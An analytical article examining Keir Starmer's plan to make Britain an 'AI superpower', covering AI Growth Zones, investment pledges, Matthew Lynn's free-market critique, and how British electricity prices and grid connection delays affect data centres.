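# Matthew Lynn on Keir Starmer's plan to make Britain an AI superpower

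## What did Starmer's government promise?

On 13 January 2025 Keir Starmer, who had become prime minister of the United Kingdom the previous July, promised to turn Britain into an "AI superpower". The same day his Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a report with 50 recommendations, and its response to each one. Over the next year and a half ministers added special areas for AI data centres, a technology deal with the United States and many investment announcements. Matthew Lynn, a financial columnist who writes for The Spectator, The Daily Telegraph and MoneyWeek, is one of the commentators who have judged the project. Whether his judgement is fair depends largely on what the government promised to do and how much of the money it announced was firmly committed.

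### The plan and the reply

Matt Clifford wrote the report. He is a technology entrepreneur who at the time chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk research. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked him for it in July 2024, as Kyle told MPs in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle led, published it as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

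Clifford argued that Britain should invest in AI, without claiming to know how fast it would improve. If progress slows, the country still gains from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and more skilled people. If progress continues and Britain has no stake in it, people elsewhere will make the decisions that shape Britain's economy. He therefore thought doing too little was riskier than doing too much. This is a decent argument for doing something, but it doesn't settle how much to spend, or whether to spend it on data centres or on getting British firms to use AI bought from abroad.

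The report has three goals. "Foundations" covers computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. "Adoption" means that public bodies should test AI in small pilots, expand the ones that work and encourage private firms to follow. "Homegrown AI" means having British companies that are important somewhere in the chain from chips to finished products. Thirty of the 50 recommendations fall under foundations and nineteen under adoption. Only the last falls under homegrown AI, and it is to create a government unit with the power to partner with private companies. One recommendation is little for the goal closest to the word "superpower", though cheaper computing and more graduates would also help British companies.

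In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), DSIT agreed with 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations, partly agreed with two and answered one by pointing to a consultation. The three exceptions were a licensed collection of British media for training AI, easier entry for graduates of the universities that produce top AI talent, and reform of the rules on mining text and data, which affect whether developers may copy protected works. Starmer had gone slightly further on the morning of the response, committing the government to all 50 in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

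"Agree" also meant different things for different recommendations. Clifford wanted a long-term plan for computing infrastructure, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. DSIT agreed, but offered a strategy by spring 2025 and a ten-year "roadmap", which is not a commitment to ten years of funding. On several recommendations about government purchasing, it agreed to "scope" the options. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) said ministers had met 38 of the 50 actions. That was the government's own count, and it included both promises to build things and promises to look into options.

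### Twenty times more public compute

The most precise target is for compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Clifford recommended that the government expand the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. At the launch it consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. DSIT accepted the target and, as a first step, promised a new machine that would at least double existing capacity.

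The government's promised twentyfold increase in public AI compute appears to be measured from 2025, after Isambard-AI came into full service. The UK government's infographic for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The target is 210 times the 2024 level, so on this promise at least ministers seem to have chosen the harder baseline. By January 2026 they had committed £2 billion to it.

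Clifford wrote that Britain would need this much growth just to keep up with rising demand, and would have to "run to stand still", so the target shouldn't be read as a bid for leadership. He also expected "sovereign" compute, by which he meant capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, to be the smallest part of what Britain uses. Most of the rest would be privately owned, some of it in Britain and some abroad. The government could therefore achieve the twentyfold rise in public compute even if the private capacity, on which most of the economic case rests, was not built.

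### What would count as a superpower?

In the January speech, Starmer said, "Mark my words, Britain will be one of the great AI superpowers." He added that this was neither boosterism nor wishful thinking. He did not say how superpower status would be measured, and neither the plan nor the reply has an agreed measure. There are at least four possible measures, and they lead to different conclusions.

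One test is whether Britain builds leading AI models, and it fits Starmer's own words best. He divided countries into those that make AI breakthroughs and export them and those that import them, and asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker". His foreword to the government's reply put Britain among the exporters and called the plan a way to make the country an AI superpower. Britain has far to go on this test. In July 2026 the foreign-policy institute Chatham House observed in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* that the frontier models, and most of the compute, were still in the United States. Clifford listed Google DeepMind's London headquarters among Britain's strengths, but the company's owner is American, so applying the test would mean deciding whether its models count as British.

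Ministers themselves lowered expectations for the alternative aim of hosting a lot of compute in Britain. In January 2026, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, said of data centres that "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Chatham House gave much the same advice and suggested the smaller aim of having enough capacity on British soil to keep critical AI services running.

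The figures are better on a third measure, the growth of British AI companies. City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) cites an index by the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, in which the country's top AI firms had raised more than £20 billion in private capital and were worth more than £45 billion combined. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, claimed that British startups had taken close to half of all European technology investment that year, though Europe is an easier standard to measure Britain against.

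By January 2026 the government also said it wanted Britain to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large rich economies. It reported that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, and it set a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In June 2026 Starmer put the number trained so far at 1.7 million. These measures may be the most useful part of the whole programme, but a country could do all of them with imported software, which is what Starmer had called being a taker. Success at adoption therefore doesn't meet the test he set in January 2025.

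### Data centres and AI Growth Zones

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or train and run AI models. The industry measures its size by the maximum electrical power it can draw, since that limits how much equipment it can hold. Britain had about 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity of all kinds in 2024, according to the House of Commons Library.

An AI Growth Zone is an area the government designates for AI data centres and helps with power and planning approvals, the two things developers most often wait for. Clifford proposed the zones partly to bring investment to former industrial towns that already have large electricity supplies. On the day of the launch, the government named Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. It was to begin with a data centre of 100 megawatts (MW) and grow to 500 MW, nearly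 a third of Britain's total data centre capacity in 2024. The plan depended on the government finding a private company to develop the site and agreeing terms with it.

Bidding for further zones opened in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI growth zones strategy* reports that the government was most interested in places that could bring at least 500 MW into use by 2030, and that it had received about 200 bids by the end of April. The government named the North East of England as a zone in September 2025 and Lanarkshire in late January 2026, by which time it had also designated two zones in Wales. The supporting reforms it announced in 2025 included electricity discounts for zones in Scotland and the North East.

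| Zone | Main places | Private investment announced | Standing of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | Culham | No sum at the launch | Depended on finding a private partner |
| North East England | Blyth, Cobalt Park | £10bn, and a "potential" £20bn more | £10bn pledged by Blackstone; the £20bn is an estimate |
| North Wales | Anglesey, Gwynedd | Part of a £28.2bn total for all five zones | Pledge |
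| South Wales | Includes Bridgend | Part of the same total | Pledge |
| Lanarkshire | North Lanarkshire | More than £8bn | £300m of finance in place by August 2026; the rest a pledge |

### Pledges and money

The government described investment loosely from the start. Starmer said in January 2025 that Britain had "already attracted" more than £25 billion since Labour took office. The written reply, published the same day, described the sum as data-centre investment that companies had announced. He then unveiled another £14 billion: £12 billion from Vantage Data Centers and £2 billion from Nscale, a British data-centre company. A year later the government credited the five zones with "generating" £28.2 billion and more than 15,000 jobs, while its infographic listed £68 billion as "pledged" since January 2025. "Pledged" is the accurate word, because none of these totals measures money spent.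 The totals also probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

The investment figure for the North East grew from £10 billion to a potential £30 billion. Blackstone, an American investment company, had committed the first £10 billion to a site near Blyth, and Starmer cited its Northumberland project in the January speech, eight months before the area became a zone. When the zone was designated, the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* added the potential for £20 billion more from future partners. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by a campaigner who writes as EuropeanPowell (2026), reports that DSIT, answering a freedom of information request, described the £20 billion as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money that anyone had promised. EuropeanPowell firmly opposes the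 zones and advised on the research behind this finding, which the pressure group Spotlight on Corruption published. But the combined authority itself called the extra investment "potential", and the government's total for all five zones is too small to include both Blackstone's £10 billion and the further £20 billion in full. If the total counts Blackstone's money and Lanarkshire's £8 billion, about £10 billion is left for Oxfordshire and the two Welsh zones together.

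The job numbers have a similar history. According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT acknowledged that the forecast of up to 5,000 jobs in the North East came from the developer, and that officials scaled it down to get the 3,400 they promised Lanarkshire.

Lanarkshire has the best evidence of actual finance. In August 2026 DataVita, the zone's developer, secured £300 million from a group of banks and public lenders to expand one data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). That is less than 4% of the £8 billion, nineteen months into the plan, though only seven months into the zone. The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million of the £300 million, so the public carries much of the risk if the project fails. Oliver Holbourn, the fund's chief executive, said that private finance can be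 hard to secure for new infrastructure on this scale. That difficulty is a fair reason for a guarantee, but it also calls for caution about the billions that have no lender yet.

The largest figure was £150 billion of future investment from abroad, discussed when Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. Four months later, the government counted less than half that sum as pledged since January 2025, so much of the £150 billion must lie outside its count. In the same week as the deal, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, joined Nscale and the chipmaker NVIDIA to announce Stargate UK, a project to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. According to Newcastle University (2025), OpenAI was to take up to 8,000 AI chips early in 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, at several sites including Cobalt Park. Stargate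 UK has since been paused. By July 2026 the Tech Prosperity Deal was also reportedly on hold, and Chatham House thought it looked like a high-water mark.

### From Starmer to Burnham

In June 2026, Starmer promised to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips to support British startups. He announced his resignation the same month, on 22 June. Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, succeeded him and, according to EuropeanPowell (2026), inherited the zones in July.

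Burnham has kept the zones. He told the Commons on 9 September that he would not go as far as a moratorium on new data centres (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). His main change is HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, which sets tests on electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and national security. "Strategic" data centres must pass these tests to qualify for faster grid connections and help with planning. A Scottish campaigner quoted by Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, considers the terms far too soft.

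## What does Matthew Lynn say about the plan?

Lynn worked for The Sunday Times in the 1990s, then wrote a column for Bloomberg until 2011. He has written weekly for MoneyWeek, a British investment magazine, since 2009. Two of his books deal with the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis: *Bust*, about Greece and the euro, and *The Long Depression*, whose subtitle gives 2031 as the end of the slump. His columns favour free markets and low taxes. In 2021 he defended Boris Johnson, then prime minister, for telling MPs that greed and capitalism had produced the Covid-19 vaccine. He criticises Conservatives as well as Labour. That same year he mocked Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, for fiddly tax rises and "creative double counting".

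Lynn's view of the AI plan is hard to find. His fullest criticisms of Labour's economic policy are in columns about British business in general, which don't mention AI. The Spectator Australia lists 25 of his columns from 20 February to 17 July (Lynn, 2026), and none has AI in its title, even in April, when Stargate UK was paused. He may well have discussed the plan elsewhere, for instance in The Telegraph. But any account of his position based on these columns is an inference from his general views, so they shouldn't be quoted as his verdict on Starmer's plan.

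### His argument, applied to AI

The fullest version of his case appeared in MoneyWeek, apparently in late January 2025, about two weeks after the launch of the plan. Lynn, in *Labour is throttling business*, argued that large companies were leaving Britain because it had become too expensive and too difficult a place to operate. Applied to AI, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. AI companies need affordable electricity, permission to build, people willing to start and fund businesses, and markets where they can raise money.
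2. Britain has the world's most expensive industrial electricity, a planning system that blocks expansion, and taxes that drive away entrepreneurs and investors.
3. Labour has raised those taxes and shows little sign of changing direction.
4. AI companies will therefore mostly build and grow elsewhere, whatever ministers announce.

Lynn himself asserts the second and third points. The government would accept most of the first, as its AI Growth Zones show. The fourth doesn't necessarily follow, because an expensive country can still attract investment if it offers something companies can't easily get elsewhere, such as researchers, or customers who want their data kept nearby. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of Britain's cost disadvantage, and Lynn gives few numbers.

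His evidence that companies are leaving is also thin. He names four: Santander, the Spanish bank, which was reportedly considering an exit; WH Smith, which was selling its high-street shops; Ineos, which had closed an ethanol plant at Grangemouth in Scotland; and WPP, an advertising group that had reportedly looked at moving its share listing to New York. Santander denied the report, and in July 2025 it agreed to buy another British bank, TSB. Lynn himself wrote in The Spectator in March 2025 that the WH Smith brand was already dead and nobody would miss it, which explains the sale well but has little to do with Labour. Of the four, only Ineos uses a great deal of energy, as data-centre operators do.

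### Energy

Lynn's argument about energy is the one that matters most for data centres, but he gives no figures for it. He writes that British industrial electricity is "now the most expensive anywhere" and, in the same sentence, that Britain's net-zero targets, its legal commitments to cut greenhouse gas emissions, are the most demanding in the world. He evidently thinks the targets push up the price, but he doesn't estimate by how much or separate their effect from that of gas prices and grid costs.

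Without that breakdown, it is hard to know what the government should do. If charges that pay for clean energy explain most of the gap with other countries, ministers could close much of it by taking those charges off business bills. If gas explains most of the gap, weaker targets would help much less, and building more wind or nuclear power might help more.

### Tax

Lynn is more specific about tax, putting the cost to companies of the rise in National Insurance, a payroll tax, at £25 billion. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, announced the rise in her first Budget, in October 2024. He also objects to new windfall taxes and to her treatment of "non-doms", residents who could keep foreign income out of British tax because their permanent home was abroad. He says many of them were investing in British companies.

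These changes would affect some AI businesses much more than others. A data centre employs few people relative to what it costs to build, so a payroll tax adds little to its costs. An AI startup spends much of its money on salaries and may also depend on wealthy individuals for its first funding. Lynn's complaints about tax therefore matter more for Britain's chances of growing its own AI companies than for its chances of hosting data centres. He doesn't say how many non-doms invested in startups or how much they invested.

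His other tax figure is misleading. He says that people who leave a family business to their heirs will face inheritance tax at 40%, and that this would in practice force a sale. But the Budget kept full relief for the first £1 million and half relief above that, so the effective rate on the rest was 20%. Few AI startups are also family businesses that someone is about to inherit.

Of the taxes Lynn has attacked, the digital services tax has the clearest link to technology. It applies to the British revenues of search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and he describes it as falling largely on American tech giants. Just before President Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, Lynn wrote that Britain could have scrapped the tax to win an exemption from them. He was writing about trade, but some of the companies that pay the tax are also among the world's largest builders of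 AI data centres.

### Planning and regulation

Lynn blames planning rules for choking off building of every kind, which he thinks leaves firms with almost no room to grow. He again gives no figures. His one example is the third runway at Heathrow, the kind of project he thinks a government should have approved 20 years ago.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because companies do build data centres in Britain. But the government also treats slow approvals as a problem. Lynn and Clifford seem to agree about much of what is wrong, though they would probably disagree about the remedy. A zone speeds up development in places that ministers choose. Lynn complains about the whole system and is unimpressed by the idea of the government backing "a few infrastructure projects".

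Lynn also complains that Britain left the European Union's single market and then did almost nothing to deregulate its own. He says that it now has some of the strictest employment laws in the world, and that firms can therefore hardly dismiss staff who perform badly. This complaint about employment law is among his weakest claims. When he wrote it, most employees had to work for an employer for two years before they could bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, which gave a young AI company plenty of time to dismiss someone who performed badly.

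Lynn was also hostile to Britain's technology laws. When Trump threatened tariffs over them in February 2025, Lynn conceded in a Spectator column that the interference was unwelcome, but argued that Trump might be doing Britain a favour because Britain had passed some terrible legislation. This is probably the closest he comes to a view on how Britain should regulate AI, and it suggests that he would want less regulation.

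### Capital markets

Young companies need investors before they make profits, and British ministers have long wanted pension funds to invest more in British businesses. Lynn opposes forcing them to do so. According to the headline of one of his MoneyWeek columns, Reeves's plan to force pension funds into British assets "won't work". According to the summary below it, the idea sounds good, but it would be better to make Britain an attractive place to invest.

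Lynn seems to think capital is short because British investments offer poor returns. If returns were better, people would invest without being forced to, and WPP would have had less reason to look at New York. The case for intervention is that pension funds may neglect good British companies out of habit, or because small investments cost too much to research. If so, government pressure could help both savers and startups. Headlines and summaries don't show how Lynn would answer this argument.

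### What he would do instead

As an alternative, Lynn calls for a "change of direction" in *Labour is throttling business*, but he doesn't list the measures. His other columns suggest they would include lower taxes, fewer rules for technology companies, and a trade deal with the United States. In March 2025 he said the governor of the Bank of England should be calling for far more radical reforms to promote growth. Lynn would presumably prefer to improve conditions for every business and let investors decide whether AI is worth the money.

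The Spectator Australia's *AI won't save Britain with one quick trick* (2025) attacks the plan directly. It has no byline, so it is not evidence of Lynn's views, but it shows how a free-market critic reaches a verdict on AI from similar premises. The article accepts that AI is a boom industry and that Britain should want a share of it, but argues that governments are bad at choosing winners because they favour prestigious projects and marginal constituencies, and react too slowly in a field where many startups fail. Its examples are Concorde, which only the British and French national airlines ever ordered, and Britishvolt, a battery company in Northumberland that collapsed despite government backing.

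Lynn also mocks the choice of Culham as the first growth zone. Researchers there have worked on nuclear fusion for 60 years without producing a commercial power plant, so he thinks it is fanciful to expect fusion to power Britain's AI. He argues that Britain needs low taxes, simple regulation and affordable energy instead.

The objection to picking winners is reasonable when applied to the state guarantee for the Lanarkshire data centres. It has less force against faster planning decisions or grid connections, which cost the state little if a company later goes bankrupt. Governments also sometimes choose well. They contributed a lot to the Covid vaccine that Lynn credited to capitalism, by paying for research and ordering doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Starmer's promise to buy AI chips for startups is based on similar reasoning, though the need is less obvious than it was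 in a pandemic.

Simon Hunt, also at The Spectator, liked parts of the plan. He thought the growth zones held "huge promise" because people with similar interests often make progress by working close together. He also welcomed the proposed national data library and a new council on energy for AI.

### Has he changed his mind?

In *Dyson won't be the last business to cut jobs*, published in July 2024 during Reeves's first week as chancellor, Lynn predicted a "corporate exodus from Labour's Britain". Dyson had just announced that it would cut 1,000 jobs in Britain, almost a third of its workforce there. Labour had not yet had time to change any taxes, so its policies can't have caused the cuts. Lynn made his prediction more than three months before the Budget that he would later blame. He may still be right about the Budget, but he expected companies to leave before he had seen what Labour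 would do.

He opened that column by imagining the good news Reeves might have hoped for, such as a big new factory from an American tech giant. Fourteen months later, American companies did announce very large investments in British AI. His Spectator titles stayed much the same. In April 2026 Lynn wrote that Reeves was "crushing the economy", and in July that a wealth tax was "bound to backfire" on Burnham. Six of the 25 titles from those months mention a tax or tax cut.

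Lynn does give Starmer some credit, calling his visit to Washington in February 2025 "surprisingly successful" and saying that Britain needed the trade agreement under discussion. He might therefore have welcomed closer ties with American technology companies, but this doesn't show that he supported the later Tech Prosperity Deal. In MoneyWeek, Lynn also reported that banks which had moved to Paris after Brexit were returning to London, and urged the City to win them back. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that global companies are giving up on Britain.

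### Would missing the AI boom matter?

If AI companies are overpriced, a country that fails to attract them may have avoided an expensive mistake. Lynn has at times sounded doubtful about the industry. In a MoneyWeek column from around the summer of 2024, he asked why the big technology companies were "moving away from AI" while they had billions in cash. The premise was wrong even then, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were each spending tens of billions of dollars that year, much of it on AI data centres. Later in 2024 he wrote that the idea of AI providers making money from advertising "does not bode well". His record on new technology is also a reason for some caution, since in 2007 he told Bloomberg's readers that the iPhone would make no long-term mark on its industry.

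But he doesn't think a bubble is necessarily a waste. In *The benefits of a stock bubble*, Lynn looked back at the dotcom boom around its 25th anniversary in March 2025. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, rose fivefold in five years and then lost 75% of its value. Lynn argues that the boom still paid for faster internet connections, made starting a company a normal career, and created new ways to finance young firms. Patient investors did well too. By his figures, someone who bought Amazon shares at the peak still made 50 times their money over the next 20 years.

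Amazon is a selective example, because nobody in 2000 knew which companies would survive. Lynn notes that 14 dotcom companies advertised during that year's Super Bowl and that only four still exist. He also says the Nasdaq had more than tripled since its peak. A tripling over 25 years is a respectable but modest return of about 4.5% a year before dividends and inflation.

He doesn't mention AI in that column, but if the comparison holds, Britain could lose something by missing the AI boom even if share prices later crash. It wouldn't lose everything on his list, because British savers can buy American shares wherever the data centres are. New companies, experienced founders, power lines and grid connections are harder to import. The computers will be less useful after the boom than the dotcom era's cables were, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. By Lynn's reasoning, then,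 Britain would gain more from a boom that leaves it with new companies and better infrastructure than from one that mainly fills data centres with imported chips.

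## Is electricity in Britain too expensive for large AI data centres?

Lynn calls British industrial electricity the most expensive anywhere, which is true among rich countries with published figures. Full Fact's *Does the UK have the 'most expensive' electricity in the world?* (2025) found that in 2024 British industrial users paid more than those in any other International Energy Agency (IEA) member with data, both before and after tax. The IEA's members are developed economies, so "anywhere" is a slight overstatement.

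British industry paid almost 50% more for electricity in 2023 than industry in France and Germany, and about four times as much as industry in the United States, according to the Office for National Statistics. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) has newer figures for Europe but not for the United States. In the second half of 2025, medium-sized business users paid more in Britain than in any of 14 EU countries. Of the 15 countries, including Britain, France was the fourth cheapest and Germany the fourth most expensive.

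These averages cover a wide range of prices. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that the largest manufacturers paid around 12p per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2025, while small ones paid over 25p. Large manufacturers pay less because they can negotiate better prices and some get government help. A big data centre can also negotiate, but it doesn't get the same help.

### Is gas or net zero to blame?

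Most of a British electricity bill goes on wholesale power, network charges and levies. Chris McDonald, an energy minister, explained in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) that the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the wholesale price. In Britain, that station usually burns gas. Suppose wind farms would sell at 3p and a gas plant at 9p. If the country needs even a little of the gas plant's output, the wind farms also get 9p, unless they have a fixed-price contract. The Independent, citing work by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), an academic group, reported that gas produces about a third of Britain's electricity but influences the cost of up to 90% of it.

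Network charges pay for cables, pylons and substations. Levies pay for government policies, and researchers at LSE count seven on electricity from April 2026, against two on gas. Several support wind, solar or nuclear power. Others fund payments to power stations for being available when supply is short, and a discount for poorer households. One levy compensates heavy industry for its network charges, so a data centre that doesn't qualify for this compensation helps pay for it.

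Those who blame gas usually point to the rise in bills. Evans (2026), in *Revealed*, attributes nearly 90% of the increase in household electricity bills since 2020 to wholesale costs, which expensive gas pushed up. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) puts policy costs at only 7% of a typical household energy bill, against 44% for wholesale energy. Policy costs are likely to be a larger share of a data centre's electricity bill, because the household bill includes gas, which carries few levies, and ministers had already moved some of the levies on households into general taxation.

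Those who blame policy usually compare Britain with other countries. Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against net-zero policies, notes in *Energy bills latest* that Britain has the highest industrial electricity prices but only middling gas prices. It concludes that Ed Miliband, energy secretary under Starmer, was wrong to call high bills a "fossil fuel penalty". The premise is sound, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also found that British businesses paid slightly less for gas than the median of the same 15 European countries.

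The conclusion is too quick, though, because it also matters how often gas sets the price of electricity. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants, so the same rise in gas prices raises its electricity prices less. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* partly attributes Britain's high prices to its unusually heavy dependence on gas, and lists cheap domestic gas as a reason American prices are low. UK Steel, a trade body quoted in ECIU's *International energy prices*, also found that wholesale costs were now the main reason British steelmakers pay more for electricity than European rivals. But steelmakers get relief from many of the levies, so their experience is a poor guide to what levies cost a data centre.

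Even if gas explains most of the recent rise in British electricity prices, it may not explain most of the gap with other countries. According to the Office for National Statistics, British industrial prices were at least 17% above the IEA median throughout the decade to 2023, and gas was cheap for much of that time. Wholesale power doesn't account for most of the difference with America either. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* puts average wholesale prices in the EU at roughly twice the American level in 2025. The European price was about $95 per megawatt-hour (MWh), so the difference was about 3.5p per kWh. British wholesale prices would have to be far above Europe's to explain the gap of nearly 20p per kWh between what average industrial users pay in Britain and America. Some of the rest comes from contracts that firms signed during the 2022 energy crisis,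 but network charges and levies must explain a good deal of it.

Lynn's suspicion of net-zero policy is partly justified. The Tony Blair Institute's *Cheaper Power 2030, Net Zero 2050* supports cutting emissions, but it also argues that decades of policy decisions built high costs into the electricity system. Dieter Helm, an Oxford economist quoted in Gibson's *Britain faces more than a DECADE of high energy bills* (2026), thinks the contracts for renewables will keep costs high until at least 2040. Dropping the net-zero targets wouldn't cancel those contracts. Moving levies from bills to general taxation would lower prices much sooner, but taxpayers would have to cover the cost.

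### What the gap costs a data centre

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year uses 876 million kWh, so each extra penny per kWh costs it £8.76 million. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the trade body techUK cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that put the yearly energy bill at about £220 million in Britain, £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. The British bill would therefore be £165 million a year higher than the American one, or almost 19p more per kWh.

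Whether £165 million is a lot depends on the owner's other costs. Kao Data, a British data-centre company, told the same committee that a 36 MW data centre costs £500 million before any computers go in. At that rate, a 100 MW building would cost about £1.4 billion, or £70 million a year over 20 years. The chips cost more and wear out sooner. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre is NVIDIA equipment. For a 100 MW data centre, a tenth of that would be roughly £2.6 billion, or £520 million a year over five years.

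The building and chips together cost about £590 million a year in either country, and electricity at American prices brings the total to £645 million. The table adds the extra cost of British electricity at three different prices. It leaves out interest and staff, and including them would make the percentages smaller.

| Price paid in Britain | Yearly bill for 100 MW | Extra cost over the US | Extra as share of total US cost |
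|---|---|---|---|
| 25p per kWh (Social Market Foundation estimate) | £220m | £165m | 26% |
| 17.5p (average manufacturer, early 2026) | £153m | £98m | 15% |
| 12p (largest manufacturers, 2025) | £105m | £50m | 8% |

A company that can put its computers anywhere would avoid paying a quarter more, and probably even 8% more. Companies can train large AI models anywhere, because nobody is waiting for an instant answer. Kao's witness said the big technology companies train where the economics make sense, which currently isn't Britain. Price matters even more to a firm that rents out space and power but doesn't own the chips. Kao estimated that energy makes up 50% of what its customers pay to be in one of its buildings, compared with 15% in the United States.

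The price of electricity matters less for running finished models than for training them. A bank or hospital may need its data to stay in Britain, and some services work better when the computers are close to the user. An 8% difference in cost might not put off these customers, though 26% could. The gap in electricity prices therefore does most harm to Starmer's hope of making Britain an AI maker, at least if that means training the largest models there.

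### Waiting for a connection

A developer can't buy electricity at any price without a grid connection. The developer applies to a network company for a set amount of power and receives an offer with a connection date. If the local cables or substations can't carry the load, the connection has to wait for upgrades, and other projects may already have a claim on the spare capacity. Some of those projects will never go ahead. A place in the queue is valuable, so developers have had good reason to apply early and at several sites. These speculative applications delay everyone behind them.

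techUK told the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that most operators wait three to eight years for power. Kao had received estimates of up to 15 years. It had the land and planning permission to add capacity at its site in Harlow, Essex, but the network company had offered the next batch of power for 2037. The date for supplying power to one techUK member's site near London had slipped by more than a decade.

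Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the committee that supply was a bigger constraint than cost. Microsoft was planning a site in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033, even if it finished the building within 18 months. It had also put at least £2.5 billion into another project, due to open at the end of 2026. Because a substation upgrade was late, for 18 months Microsoft would have to be ready to shut down the whole data centre at 20 minutes' notice. He said Britain couldn't currently support a one-gigawatt data centre. Microsoft has an interest in getting grid connections sooner, but it has little reason to invent a power shortage when it has already spent billions on a building.

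Delay can cost more than expensive electricity. If the chips in the 100 MW example sat idle for a year, their owner would lose £520 million of their useful life, over three times the highest estimate of how much more a year's electricity would cost in Britain than in America. In practice the owner would send the chips to another country to avoid this loss, but that wouldn't help Britain.

*Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) reports that Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had announced for its data centre at Loughton in Essex, withdrew in October 2026 over concerns about the power supply. By then, the date for grid power had been pushed back to the 2030s, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Nscale said it remained committed to the project. Wheatley (2026) suggests in *Neocloud operator Nscale's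 IPO plans could be at risk* that losing Microsoft could also hurt Nscale's plans to sell shares to the public.

Ministers had been trying to fix the queue for grid connections for some time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) called these connections the biggest obstacle to the zones. The department promised to remove speculative projects from the queue, give the freed capacity to projects of national importance, and reserve connection points for zones in advance. It also planned to explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The department thought its measures could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

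The National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans the grid, is separately making projects prove that they are ready before they get a firm place in the queue. In April 2026 techUK said this process had removed some speculative bids and that the industry now broadly agreed on the solution. Kao saw a willingness to act but thought the pace was too slow. Reordering the queue gives serious projects priority but adds no substations, and moving a data centre forward may push back a factory or a housing estate.

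### Why did OpenAI pause Stargate UK?

Stargate UK was separate from the Loughton project, although Nscale was involved in both. Nscale was to provide the data centres and NVIDIA the chips, to serve customers who needed OpenAI's models to run in Britain. OpenAI's commitment was loose, since the first 8,000 chips were a maximum and the later 31,000 were only a possibility.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI said it still saw huge potential in Britain and would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg also attributed the pause to OpenAI reining in its spending plans before an expected public share sale.

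Energy costs are a believable complaint, but they don't explain the timing well. British electricity was already the most expensive among IEA countries when OpenAI announced the project. The average price businesses paid then fell by 6.2% in the year to early 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The war in Iran, which began in February, may have worsened the outlook because it pushed up gas prices.

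The extra cost was also modest by OpenAI's standards. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 8,000 of them would draw 16 MW. Even at the highest price in the table, running them in Britain would cost about £26 million a year more than in America. Running the full 31,000 would cost about £100 million a year more. Stargate UK was meant for customers who wanted computing in Britain, and they should have been more willing than most to pay extra.

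OpenAI's complaint about regulation is harder to judge because the statement didn't name a rule. It was most likely about copyright. The government had dropped its idea of letting AI developers use protected works unless the owners opted out, and techUK told MPs that British law was now less certain than the law in the EU, the United States or Japan. Kao thought copyright law mattered for training models but not for running them. Microsoft disagreed, saying that limits on text and data mining also affect running and adjusting models. If Kao is right, copyright was a poor reason to pause Stargate UK.

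Bloomberg's account fits the timing better. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to cut optional spending, and a small project in an expensive country is an obvious place to start. High energy prices could still have made Britain one of the first candidates for cuts. OpenAI also had a reason to stress the conditions that ministers could change, because it might want better terms later. It doesn't appear to have restarted the project. The episode is therefore some evidence that British electricity prices deter AI companies, but weaker evidence than the headlines suggested.

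### The government's discounts

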